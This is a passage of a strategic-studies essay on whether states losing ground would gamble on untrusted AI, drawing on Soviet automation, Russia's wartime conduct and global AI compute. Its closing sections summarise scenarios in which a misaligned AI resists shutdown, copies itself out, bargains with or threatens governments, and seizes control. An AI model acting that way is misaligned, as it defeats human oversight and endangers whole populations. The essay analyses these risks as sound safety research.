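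Miles argues that Able Archer did not bring the world close to nuclear war. The story that it did depends mainly on the account of Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, which later authors have repeated. Warsaw Pact intelligence services had watched similar exercises in earlier years without alarm. In July 1981 Andropov told the head of the East German secret police that the United States was preparing for war but not willing to start one. Russian memoirs of the period treat the Soviet downing of a Korean airliner in September 1983 as the most dangerous moment and do not mention Able Archer.

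Miles also says RYaN was still a research project in 1983. About a month before the exercise, Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran KGB foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that the fundamental decisions about it "have yet to be taken". The KGB and its allies did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986.

This could still be consistent with the Advisory Board's description of a model that had been running since 1979, because the KGB could have been producing the power score for years before it had a working system for detecting an imminent attack. The documents Miles cites on this point concern the detection system, while the power score measured a slower change in the balance of power.

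Torigian (2021), in *H-Diplo Article Review 1024*, accepts Miles's account of Able Archer but questions how much it reveals about the danger of nuclear war. Because the exercise was routine, Soviet calm during it doesn't show how leaders would have reacted to something more alarming. Torigian suggests that a false alarm on 26 September 1983 may be a better test. According to The Conversation, the Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, suspected an error and ignored the warning. Historians still dispute the details, but Torigian thinks the Soviets may have distrusted their warning system because they considered an attack unlikely.

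The evidence that Soviet leaders had a long-term fear of American superiority is stronger than the evidence that they expected an attack that November. Even Miles finds that Warsaw Pact officials were seriously worried about the balance of power. The long-term fear also matters more here, because the KGB had begun its model years before Able Archer.

### Confidence, doubt and machines without aims

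Neither account of RYaN shows Soviet leaders gambling on a computer they distrusted. If the Advisory Board is right that they depended heavily on the model, they probably did so because they trusted it too much. If Miles is right, doubts about RYaN limited its influence. Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, called it a "burdensome waste of time". Vadim Zagladin, a senior Soviet official, argued that Moscow should distrust any such system because American computers had mistaken flocks of geese for Soviet missiles.

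Perimeter comes closer to a gamble, because its designers must have known that sensors and communications could fail. But if Yarynich's account is correct, they responded to that danger by keeping the system inactive in peacetime and leaving the final decision to officers.

Those precautions suited a machine with no aims of its own. A broken sensor might cause a catastrophe, but a misaligned AI might also hide its faults or persuade someone to switch the system on. Soviet leaders had to worry only about malfunctions, so their willingness to automate is weak evidence that they would have accepted an AI with doubtful goals.

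### Whether states that are losing ground automate

Rendall and colleagues cite James Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb* when they remark on automation's appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They treat the Soviet system as a precedent for automating launch decisions. The Soviet Union was losing ground, and advisers reportedly persuaded Andropov that it would keep falling behind the United States in economic power and scientific expertise.

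But the Soviet Union was "weaker" only in comparison with the United States. It had more than 7,000 strategic nuclear weapons in the late 1970s and could afford Perimeter, an elaborate system of sensors, bunkers and rockets. It was trailing its rival but was not a losing side. A government on the verge of defeat would probably have lacked the time and money to build such a system.

Decline also doesn't explain when the idea of automatic retaliation arose, since Nikita Khrushchev spoke of Soviet rockets firing automatically in 1959, when the country was much more confident about its future. Blair wrote that the United States had its own version of the doomsday machine, although it never gave a computer the power to trigger its arsenal. Britain declined for decades as a nuclear power without automating retaliation. Its prime ministers instead leave sealed letters telling submarine commanders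 what to do if the government is destroyed.

Fear of a strike on the leadership seems to explain Soviet automation better than decline alone. This supports Horowitz and colleagues' argument that states worried about their ability to strike back will be the most willing to automate. Decline can add to that fear, because a richer rival can build faster and more accurate weapons. But a state can also reduce the fear by making its forces harder to destroy, as the Soviet Union was doing. The Advisory Board expected that by the late 1990s, 75% of the Soviet strategic arsenal would be on mobile launchers, submarines or aircraft that could survive an attack, up from 25% in 1979. Perimeter reportedly remained in service long after the Cold War, which suggests that a state may keep an automated system after the fear that led to it has faded.

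## Russia in the war against Ukraine

Russia inherited most of the Soviet nuclear arsenal, along with Perimeter, but its economy is much smaller than the Soviet Union's was and it has fewer allies. It is far behind the United States and China in AI but could still devastate either of them, which makes it a trailing power. Since February 2022 it has also been fighting a war in Ukraine that went badly almost from the start. President Vladimir Putin has had to choose several times between accepting a loss and taking a larger risk. His choices are the best recent evidence of how the leader of a trailing power behaves under strain.

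### Motives for the invasion

The political scientist Barry Posen argues in *Putin's Preventive War* that Russia's invasion fits the theory of preventive war. If Ukraine had joined NATO, the balance of power would have shifted permanently against Russia. NATO countries were already training and arming Ukrainian troops, so Putin probably thought he had little time left to act before the losses and risks became too great. Roberts, in *'Now or Never'*, adds that Putin feared a stronger Ukraine would try to retake Crimea, which Russia had seized in 2014, or might acquire nuclear weapons.

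Ukraine's own military power grew too slowly to explain the war in Fearon's or Powell's model. Ukraine's military budget rose from 3% of Russia's in 2013 to 11% in 2020, and its armed forces grew from 15% to 23% of the size of Russia's, according to Russia Matters' *What Led to Putin’s Blunder in Ukraine?* (2023). Joining NATO would have shifted power suddenly, and in those models sudden shifts can lead to war. The preventive-war explanation therefore depends on whether Putin thought Ukraine was about to join.

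In *Correspondence* (Goldgeier, Taylor and Posen, 2026), James Goldgeier and Brian Taylor object that Ukraine was not on a path to NATO membership in 2021–22. The German chancellor had told Putin that Ukraine would not join within 30 years, and Putin reportedly rejected peace deals that would have kept it out. In *NATO Did Not Cause Putin’s Imperial War* (2025), they argue that Putin's imperial beliefs matter far more than NATO. *Plan Z* compares the rival explanations on four points where their predictions differ, and on each it finds the evidence hard to reconcile with the view that Russia mainly wanted security.

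Posen replies that he claims only that Putin's motives were partly preventive. He could not prove more than that in his article, because he assumes the theory is correct and uses it to interpret incomplete facts. But his critics also describe a leader trying to avoid a loss. Goldgeier and Taylor write that Putin saw mounting evidence that he was "losing Ukraine" politically. They disagree with Posen about whether Putin feared for Russia's security or for its control over Ukraine.

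Prospect theory seems to fit either version. Costanzo's *Risk, Reward, and Ruin* uses it to explain why Putin abandoned the careful risk-taking of his earlier wars. But Marandici's *Loss Aversion, Neo-imperial Frames and Territorial Expansion* (2022) finds that Putin's view of his position moved repeatedly between gain and loss before Russia annexed Crimea. Because his reference point changed so often, analysts can easily choose one after the fact.

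A third explanation is that Putin expected an easy victory. Russia Matters suggests that this optimism may have been decisive. Security officials and a Ukrainian ally had assured him that Russian troops would meet little resistance. Some of the troops packed their dress uniforms for the invasion. Russia's foreign intelligence agency and general staff reportedly had doubts. In March, Putin told Israel's prime minister that the Ukrainians were tougher than he had been told. His optimism was not unusual, since America's top general also expected the Russians to reach Kyiv in a few days.

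The invasion is therefore weaker evidence of a willingness to gamble than Japan's attack in 1941, which went ahead after Admiral Nagano had explained why Japan might lose. Fear of losing Ukraine may have motivated Putin, but he seems to have thought the risk was moderate. A ruler with such advisers might also enlist an unreliable AI out of misplaced confidence, rather than as a gamble, because nobody dared to tell him about its faults.

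### The nuclear scare of autumn 2022

By September 2022, Putin could no longer expect an easy victory. Ukrainian troops broke through in the Kharkiv region in the north-east and retook most of it. They were also advancing on Kherson, the only regional capital Russia had captured since February. A large Russian force was defending it with the river Dnipro behind it.

American officials began to fear that Putin would use a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield. The journalist Bob Woodward reports in *Excerpts From 'War'* that their estimate of the chance rose from about 5% to 10%, and then to 50%. But according to ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*, Woodward's book says the chance was 50% if Ukrainian forces surrounded 30,000 Russian troops in Kherson. The New York Times, as summarised by 112.ua, similarly put the chance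 at 5–10%, rising to 50% if Russian defences collapsed.

The 50% estimate applied only if Ukraine surrounded the troops. If there was a 20% chance of that, and a 5% chance of nuclear use otherwise, the overall chance of nuclear use was 14% (0.2 × 50% plus 0.8 × 5%). Ukraine never surrounded the troops, because Russia announced a retreat on 9 November and got its force across the river within days. Russia's restraint therefore doesn't show that the 50% estimate was wrong.

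The estimates are hard to check because they come from secret intelligence, mostly through unnamed officials. Several reports of the same figure may share a source. The reports also differ on who was discussing nuclear weapons. Woodward writes of conversations inside the Kremlin. The New York Times account describes an intercepted conversation in which General Sergei Surovikin, the Russian commander in Ukraine, discussed using nuclear weapons to stop Ukrainian troops from crossing the Dnipro and reaching Crimea. An official quoted by Sciutto, in *US prepared ‘rigorously’ for potential Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine*, mentions only "lower levels of the Russian system".

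Sciutto's sources add that the United States never saw Russia preparing its nuclear forces for such a strike, though it might have missed the movement of one or two small weapons. Bugos (2022), in *Russian Officials Talk Nuclear War, U.S. Intelligence Says*, reports that American officials disagreed about what the intelligence meant. *The Fall Crisis of 2022* (2025) says only parts of the administration saw a heightened risk. Kühn (2026), in *What We Know And What We Don’t Know About The Fall Crisis*, cites an estimate of "fifty percent or higher" and notes that scholars have paid the episode little serious attention. William Burns, then head of the CIA, gave the strongest public confirmation in 2024, when he said there had been a "genuine risk".

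Others thought the danger was exaggerated. Giles (2023) argues in *Russian nuclear intimidation* that Western alarm came more from Russian leaders' rhetoric than from how the Russian military plans to use nuclear weapons. In October 2022 the Institute for the Study of War (2022), an American research group, pointed out that Putin's stated red lines had already been crossed several times without a nuclear response. Its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 6* judged that senior Russian commanders probably knew that using nuclear weapons would have serious consequences for Russia and gain it little on the battlefield.

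By some counts, Russia made 135 nuclear threats between February 2022 and the end of 2024, but Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, argues that most did not deserve to be taken seriously. His argument is persuasive for public threats, which were meant to frighten the West, but less persuasive for private conversations, unless the speakers expected the Americans to be listening.

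### Warnings and the retreat from Kherson

President Biden responded with a message warning Putin of "catastrophic consequences", and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin called his Russian counterpart, Sergei Shoigu, on 21 October. Austin said that if Russia used a nuclear weapon, the United States would reconsider the limits on its weapons supplies to Ukraine, and China, India, Turkey and Israel would isolate Russia. Two days later Shoigu called Western ministers and claimed that Ukraine might set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. American officials feared he was preparing an excuse for a Russian nuclear strike.

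Admiral Rob Bauer, who chaired NATO's military committee at the time, later described the American message more bluntly. He said the United States had threatened to destroy Russia's forces in Ukraine with conventional weapons, according to Euromaidan Press' *US warned Russia it would “be very, very sorry”* (2026). Woodward reports that Biden privately ruled out a nuclear response if Russia used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in Ukraine, and avoided committing himself to any other response. The United States may therefore have threatened more than Biden had decided to do.

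It isn't clear which warning mattered, or whether any did. American officials think pressure from China and India helped, but one of them told Sciutto he could not prove it. Some of the best-known contacts came too late to explain the retreat from Kherson. Burns met the head of Russian foreign intelligence on 14 November, the same day Biden met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, and Russia had already left by then.

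Retreat may also have been more attractive. A tactical nuclear weapon would have done limited damage to spread-out Ukrainian troops, and it could have brought the United States into the war and ended China's support for Russia. By withdrawing, Putin gave up a city and some land around it but kept his army, his office and the rest of the territory he still held. Saddam Hussein had a similar choice in 1991, when he could lose Kuwait and still rule Iraq.

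### Mobilisation, annexation and Wagner

Putin took several smaller risks instead. On 21 September he called up 300,000 reservists, after avoiding mobilisation for seven months. Hundreds of thousands of people left Russia in the following weeks. On 30 September he declared that four Ukrainian regions, including Kherson, were part of Russia, although his army did not fully control any of them. In October Russia began large-scale attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid.

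Annexing Kherson made it harder for Putin to back down, because retreat now meant giving up land he had called Russian. American officials feared that he would see its loss as an attack on Russia itself. Yet he gave up the city six weeks later. A leader who controls the press and has no strong opponents can still abandon a goal he has publicly committed to.

The closest parallel to enlisting an untrusted AI is Russia's use of Wagner, a private army run by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. Russia was short of infantry, so from the summer of 2022 it let Prigozhin recruit in prisons, where he offered convicts a pardon after six months at the front. By December, American officials estimated that Wagner had about 50,000 fighters in Ukraine, 40,000 of them convicts. The Russian army supplied Wagner with ammunition and heavy weapons, and Wagner led the long assault on the city of Bakhmut.

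Prigozhin spent the spring of 2023 publicly insulting Russia's military leaders. In June the defence ministry ordered irregular units to sign contracts putting them under its control, and Prigozhin refused. His fighters then seized the army's headquarters in Rostov, shot down several Russian aircraft and drove towards Moscow, turning back only after a deal. He died in a plane crash two months later.

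It isn't publicly known whether Putin had serious doubts about Prigozhin when he let him build this force. But by the spring of 2023 the danger was hard to miss, and Putin still left him in command of an army he needed. The order meant to bring Wagner under control also provoked the mutiny, which is a warning for any state that plans to restrain a powerful AI after coming to depend on it. A capable AI might be harder to stop than Prigozhin, who needed supplies and followers and was a person the government could bargain with.

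| Decision | Main danger | What Putin did |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise reservists | Unrest and mass emigration | Took the risk |
| Annex four regions | Harder to retreat or settle | Took the risk |
| Build up Wagner | An army outside the state's full control | Took the risk, and faced a mutiny |
| Hold Kherson to the end | Loss of up to 30,000 troops | Retreated |
| Use a nuclear weapon | War with the United States, and isolation | Held back |

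### Threats and restraint since 2024

In August 2024 Ukrainian troops invaded Russia's Kursk region, the first foreign occupation of Russian territory since the Second World War, but Putin again avoided nuclear weapons. He brought in more than 10,000 soldiers from North Korea, with which he had signed a defence treaty in June. This reinforced Russia's army without another unpopular mobilisation.

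On 19 November 2024, shortly after the United States allowed Ukraine to fire longer-range American missiles into Russia, Putin approved a new nuclear doctrine. According to Obozrevatel's *"Сигнал" для Заходу*, the doctrine allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatens the territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus, or to a massed launch of missiles or drones across the border. The 2020 version allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only if the attack threatened the state's existence. Washington Examiner's *Putin’s nuclear brinkmanship and Potemkin’s village* calls the revision a modest change. Putin had announced its main points in September, before the American decision.

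Two days later Russia struck a weapons plant in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with a new missile, the Oreshnik. The missile can carry nuclear warheads, but *Russia's New Oreshnik Ballistic Missile*, from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says this one carried a conventional warhead. Russia meant the strike to look frightening, but it notified the United States shortly before the launch, which reduced the chance that Washington would mistake the strike for a nuclear attack.

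Since then, Ukraine has repeatedly sent many drones into Russia, and in June 2025 it damaged some of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers. Obozrevatel reports that the Institute for the Study of War does not think years of such attacks have made nuclear use more likely. In November 2026 the former president Dmitry Medvedev wrote that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia considered a nuclear strike, but he conceded that Russia had not yet directly needed one. *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line* (Sanders, 2026) reports that days before Medvedev's statement, Putin had joined the American and Chinese presidents in declaring that no one can win a nuclear war.

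Desyatnikov (2026), in *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, argues that Russia's nuclear threats limited American military support for Ukraine under Biden but had lost much of their effect by late 2025. A state that benefits from seeming reckless will exaggerate how much risk it would accept, so its threats to automate weapons or release a dangerous AI might be equally misleading.

### The war at the end of 2026

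In late 2026, Russia was neither winning nor close to defeat. *Map shows how Ukraine war shifted* (Cole, 2026) reports that the front had barely moved between May and November and that Russia lost more ground than it gained in September and October. According to LBC's *Could the war in Ukraine be over in 2027?*, Russia still held about a fifth of Ukraine but had lost at least 280,000 servicemen.

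In November, Russia and Ukraine held talks in Abu Dhabi, the first since February, and agreed to exchange prisoners. They made no progress on territory because Russia still demanded the part of the Donbas region it had failed to capture. Dixon and Beznosiuk (2026), in *The current approach to peace talks won't end Russia's war in 2027*, write that Russian negotiators claimed to have no mandate even to discuss halting attacks on the electricity grid.

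Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was ready to freeze the war along the existing front. *Ukraine's president is ready to freeze the war where it stands* (Zoria, 2026) quotes his warning that Russia would lose a million troops taking the further 6,000 square kilometres it wanted, though he has an obvious interest in discouraging an attack. The American government wanted a deal by early January 2027, according to Glavred's *Трамп поспішає укласти мир до січня, Путін вимагає Донбас*, which cites the Financial Times. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Putin plans to continue war against Ukraine until at least spring 2027* (2026) reports that American and European intelligence agencies expected Putin to keep fighting at least until the end of winter.

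A leader who expected defeat would have good reason to accept such a freeze. Putin's refusal suggests that he still expected to gain from fighting. It could also mean that he needed larger gains to justify the losses to people at home, as Goemans's theory predicts for some repressive regimes. In either case, Russia was under severe strain but did not yet fit the definition of a losing side.

### Russia's AI systems and computing power

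Russia's best-known AI systems are GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sberbank, and Alisa, from the internet company Yandex. ČT24's *Rusko v AI zaostává. Putin se bojí cizích hodnot* reports that their developers trained both with help from Western and Chinese models. In 2025 the state oil company Rosneft said it was technically impossible to require Russian companies to develop and train AI entirely by themselves. Sberbank's head claims that the latest GigaChat is approaching leading Chinese models, but he is promoting his company's product.

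A lack of computing power is a major obstacle for Russia. Sanctions restrict its access to advanced chips, and it cannot make enough of its own. 24hod.sk's *Rusko zaostáva v umelej inteligencii, Putin varuje pred prenikaním cudzích hodnôt* gives the following figures for all data centres, not only those that run AI.

| Country | Data-centre capacity (gigawatts) | Multiple of Russia's |
|---|---|---|
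| United States | 50.4 | 28 |
| China | 30.9 | 17 |
| Russia | 1.8 | 1 |

The war makes the shortage worse. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones struck Yandex and Sberbank sites that made up about 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity. Glavcom's *Війна проти України руйнує амбіції Путіна у сфері штучного інтелекту*, a summary of New York Times reporting, says that Putin has approved new data centres in the coal-mining regions of Kuzbas and Yakutia, where old mines might protect them. A Russian technology investor quoted there estimates that a serious competitor to the leading models would cost billions or tens of billions of dollars. Russia is also short of experts. Russia Matters cites an estimate that at least 100,000 IT specialists left the country in the first year of the war.

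Russian companies partly make up for this by using foreign models. The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026) attributes the demand for Chinese models to lower costs and the ability to run them on Russian infrastructure. Many companies install open-weight Chinese models, such as Qwen and DeepSeek, on their own servers. Sanctions or a change of policy in Beijing can't easily take away these copies, but the companies still need chips to run them.

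Putin distrusts foreign AI. He said in November 2026 that a model trained on foreign values quietly passes them on to millions of users. The government responded with more state control. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026) reports that a new law puts domestic models under state control. A GigaChat developer told the New York Times that the security services check whether GigaChat's answers fit "traditional values".

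Russian companies are therefore using AI that President Putin calls untrustworthy, because the domestic alternatives are worse or more expensive. This is only a mild form of enlistment, because Putin objects to foreign influence, not to systems that might escape human control. Running a model on a Russian server keeps its maker from switching it off or reading the data, but it doesn't remove any unwanted behaviour the model learned in training.

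The war also gives Russia a reason to depend more on AI. According to Glavcom, Russian officials see AI as a way to overcome a shortage of workers. This fits Kempkey and colleagues' argument about wartime staff shortages.

### Autonomy in Russian weapons

Drones provide the clearest evidence of military autonomy. Electronic jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish an attack by itself is valuable. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets on its own, using a small computer with a chip from the American company Nvidia. The report came from Russia's enemy, and it is unclear how often or how accurately the drone chooses targets without human help.

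Many of Russia's short-range drones also avoid jamming while keeping a person in control. They unwind a thin fibre-optic cable as they fly, and radio jamming cannot block the commands the pilot sends through it. Russia's army therefore seems to want drones that work under jamming, and it accepts autonomy where that is the easiest solution.

The most worrying project is Poseidon, an unmanned torpedo with a nuclear reactor and a nuclear warhead. Putin announced it in 2018 and said in October 2025 that Russia had tested it under nuclear power. Because radio signals travel badly through water, it would have to navigate long distances with little or no human contact. Russia presents it as a way to retaliate despite American missile defences, the motive for automation that Horowitz and colleagues describe. But a torpedo doesn't need general intelligence to steer towards a target, which is a different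 task from deciding to attack it.

There is no good public evidence that Russia lets AI command troops, order large attacks by itself or decide to launch nuclear weapons. Russia has accepted machines that may make deadly mistakes, such as a V2U drone that destroys the wrong vehicle. Such a drone cannot take over an army, so using it does not mean accepting a system that might turn on the government.

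### Russia with better access to AI

If Russia obtained much more capable AI systems, it would probably use them widely in the war. It is short of soldiers and workers, and Putin has accepted serious risks to make up such shortages, including by relying on Wagner. Russia would probably be more cautious about giving a single system broad authority. Putin has kept the gravest decisions for himself, and after Wagner's mutiny the state broke up the group and took over most of its forces.

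However, a series of small handovers could bypass that caution. In the earlier model of a losing leader, a dictator who expected to survive defeat refused to enlist an AI that might kill him. Suppose such a leader values victory at 100 and a survivable defeat at 80, and an AI that runs only part of his drone fleet has a 15% chance of winning him the war. It also has a 40% chance of turning on him, but its limited powers mean that would leave him at 75 instead of 0. His expected gain is 3 (0.15 × 20) and his expected loss is 2 (0.4 × 5), so he accepts. He might make the same calculation for air defence, logistics and intelligence. If copies of the same AI ran all of these and acted together, their combined power could be far greater than he had considered in any single decision.

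Russia could therefore become a dangerous enlister of untrusted AI, although nothing it has done so far shows that it would knowingly risk losing control of the state. Its nuclear weapons increase the danger, since even a mediocre AI could contribute to a catastrophe by giving false warnings of an attack. Better American AI could also make Russia fear for its nuclear forces and become more willing to automate them.

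Putin has never faced the most severe test of his restraint, which would be a collapse of the front that also threatened his rule. In 2022 he could retreat from Kherson and stay in power, and at the end of 2026 he could still accept a freeze that left him with a fifth of Ukraine. Such a collapse would remove those options. He would then resemble the leader in the earlier model who expects prison or execution and enlists the AI.

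## Who has frontier AI, and how far behind the others are

Russia is short of advanced chips, but it probably has far more computing power than most governments and movements that are losing a war. The losing sides' willingness to gamble on an AI system hardly matters if they lack either a capable model or the computers to run it. They are only a few months behind in models but very far behind in computing power.

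### Computing power by country and company

Analysts measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same power. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, growing 3.3-fold a year. Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts it at around 20 million. At that growth rate, the total would rise from 17.1 million to 20 million in less than two months.

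Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates where this computing power has ended up since 2022.

| Place | Share of AI computing power |
|---|---|
| United States | 72% |
| China, including chips it makes itself | About 10% |
| All other countries | About 18% |

Ownership is similarly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies have data centres abroad, so they probably own some of the 18% in other countries.

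Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*. Most AI computing power probably goes to someone other than the frontier developers, according to You, although the developers' share is growing. Many chips could therefore run other people's models, but a few American companies control most of these chips.

China is a distant second. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could close much of the gap with the American companies, because that would take millions of chips. Chinese production is also unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI projects that Huawei, China's leading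 maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

Even rich countries are far behind the United States and China. In May 2025, Epoch AI found that Germany, Japan and France played only marginal roles in large clusters of AI chips. A chart by Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, shows that the two countries account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models.

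Späth (2026) concludes in *The Great AI Game* that no other state can secure independent access to everything advanced AI requires, however much it spends. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip. A government that is losing a war will therefore have to use a frontier model that somebody else made.

### Lags of a few months

A capability lag is the time between the best system reaching a level of ability and another group of systems reaching it. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best models. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, put the lag at four to seven months for cyber skills specifically, which a state at war would especially want.

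The premise that weak actors lack frontier AI is true, but these lags make it less reassuring than it sounds. A losing side can download a system about as good as the best one available last spring or summer.

The real gap may be larger than the estimates. Tests cover only some of what makes a system useful, and a developer can train a model to do well on the kinds of tasks they contain. Companies may also use their best models internally before releasing them. If a company did so for three months, a rival four months behind its released model would be seven months behind its best one.

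The lag could also change. Späth says second-tier states still have access to advanced AI mainly because open models repeatedly catch up within months. He expects the future of this pattern to depend on a contest between companies trying to protect their models' abilities and rivals trying to reproduce those abilities more cheaply.

A short lag also makes it harder for frontrunners to be careful. If a company paused for four months to test its next system, free models might catch up with the one it was already selling.

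### Running a system at scale

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. As an example of how much AI use a modern war requires, Späth describes the United States' attack on Iran in February 2026. The US military used the Maven Smart System, which combines Anthropic's Claude with data software from Palantir. Maven helped planners select more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. At its peak it used roughly 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes) a day, as much as about 80,000 heavy civilian users.

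That is about 230,000 tokens a second, which would take 230 chips if each could process 1,000 tokens a second, an invented figure, or 2,300 chips if each could process only 100. Either number is tiny beside the 660,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers may have brought into China. So a small government might be able to run an AI that plans its war if it also had electricity, engineers and a site the enemy could not bomb.

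Smaller models could reduce the requirement further. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but achieved comparable results on several benchmarks. These results don't show that the smaller model could replace the larger one in a difficult war.

Computing power matters much more if the danger comes from many copies working together. A company with a million chips can run 1,000 times as many copies of the same model as a government with a thousand. The company could use them to design weapons or build better AI systems, while the government might have barely enough copies to run its army. A losing side is therefore much more likely to get a capable planner than a large automated research programme.

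### Ways to get a system

A losing side could download a capable system, pay for one, receive one from a patron state or steal one.

Downloading is the easiest way to get an AI system. Nobody can take the copy back, and no company can see how it is used. But the system will be some months behind the frontier, and the user has to supply the computers and the expertise.

A customer that pays for access gets a better system and doesn't need its own chips, because the provider runs it. But the provider can refuse a customer, limit what the system does or cut off access during a war. A government under sanctions might not get access at all. The provider's control is also a safeguard, because the provider could shut the system down if it turned against the customer and someone noticed in time.

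A patron state could supply a client government with the model, the chips and the engineers. It might withhold its best system for fear that the enemy would capture it or that the client would pass it on. But it might also lend a system it considers too dangerous to use at home to a client desperate enough to gamble on it, because the client would bear most of the risk.

Stealing a frontier model would take a skilled intelligence service, which poor states can have. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman says that North Korea steals money around the world through its intelligence services. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any country's lead in AI short-lived. However, a stolen model does not improve when its maker releases a better one. The thief may also lack the maker's tools for monitoring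 the model, which would make it harder to notice if something was wrong.

| Route | Quality of the system | Computers | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Months behind the frontier | The user's own | Nobody, once the user has a copy |
| Paid access | The best version on sale | The provider's | The provider |
| Patron state | Whatever the patron will share | Perhaps the patron's | The patron, if it keeps control |
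| Theft | Frontier at the time of the theft | The user's own | Nobody, once the thief has a copy |

Under the invented numbers in the earlier comparison of the two claims, the losing side would contribute as much danger as a frontrunner if its chance of having a capable system rose only from 2% to 6%. Open-weight models alone could plausibly cause that increase. Whether they do depends on how capable a system must be to matter, and on whether its ability relative to other systems also matters.

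### Absolute and relative danger

If an AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, the frontrunner's system reaches that level first, and open-weight models reach it about four months later. The lag then only delays the risk from weaker actors. After those four months, far more people have a dangerous system than when only the frontrunner had one.

An older AI may still be dangerous when others have better ones, because it could help someone make biological weapons. Shulman considers these the weapons of mass destruction that depend least on large amounts of equipment, so an attacker relies more on scientific skill. A better AI might help people develop a vaccine, but it would not stop the older one from designing a pathogen.

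The lag gives more protection if a misaligned AI has to defeat opponents who have AI systems of their own. If ability doubles at a steady rate, the defenders' advantage is

2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

where both times are in months.

| Lag | Ability doubles every (invented) | Defenders' advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 2 times |
| 7 months | 4 months | 3.4 times |
| 4 months | 2 months | 4 times |
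| 7 months | 2 months | 11.3 times |

Faster progress therefore has opposite effects on the two kinds of danger. AI systems reach any given level of ability sooner, but a four-month-old system is weaker compared with the best.

Defenders benefit from having better AI only if they use it. A power company that takes a year to replace its security software gains nothing from a four-month lead. Attack may also be easier than defence. If an attacker needs only a quarter of the defender's ability to succeed, an AI half as capable as the defender's is still dangerous. Rendall and colleagues report that analysts disagree about this. Some fear that AI could favour attackers or find the submarines and mobile missiles on which nuclear deterrence depends, while Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if they were backed by superintelligence.

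A misaligned AI would also have to defeat its own user before it faced anyone else. A losing government may have few experts left and no second AI to watch the first, so an older system might overthrow it easily and still be far too weak to defeat the United States. This would be a catastrophe for that country, but stronger states could probably contain the AI. Containment would be much harder if the country had nuclear weapons, since an AI in control of them could threaten anyone who tried to intervene.

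### Offers from a misaligned AI

A misaligned AI might approach people itself, so they might not have to look for one. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) reports Miller's argument that someone close to death, for instance on the losing side of a war, might rationally set a dangerous AI free. The losing leader in the earlier model takes the same gamble. Miller's argument assumes that the desperate person already controls such an AI.

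In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Lukas Gloor describes how a superintelligent AI that feared being shut down might send copies of its code and engineering instructions to foreign governments, ideally ones with "little to lose and a lot to gain". It would promise to help them dominate the world if they built a second version and gave it control of their strategic resources. A losing side would then have a frontier system without developing, buying or stealing one.

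Gloor reasons that almost any goal is easier to achieve if the AI keeps running, so it would resist being shut down even if it did not value survival for its own sake. For the argument to hold, the AI must pursue a lasting goal and be able to plan far ahead and send out its code without anyone stopping it. The government must also be able to run the code and believe enough of the promise to try. Gloor lists this as one possible strategy and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

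Shulman describes a misaligned AI that has taken over its own servers, copied itself out and offered its services to countries that are behind. It would ask them for workers and physical infrastructure, such as robot factories or data centres under its control, and in return provide technology to help them catch up. Some of the benefits could be immediate and easy to check, which would help overcome distrust. The AI could also point out that another government might accept if this one refused, and it could threaten individual leaders.

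He compares this with the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire. The Spaniards were few, but they attracted local groups that resented Aztec rule, and these allies made up most of the force that overthrew it. The Spaniards later subjugated their allies too. An AI might need even fewer allies if it could quickly make them too dangerous to attack.

Shulman's examples of possible partners for an untrusted AI are North Korea, China and Russia. All three have nuclear weapons and are behind the United States in AI, but none is a losing side, so his argument applies better to trailing powers and close seconds.

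A losing side would also be a poor choice for the AI. Such a side might accept almost any terms, but it could fall before it finished building a data centre, or the enemy could bomb the site. A stable, isolated state with nuclear weapons might be less eager but could protect the AI much better. A losing side would be the better choice mainly if the AI needed very little hardware or had nowhere else to go.

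### Objections to the patron argument

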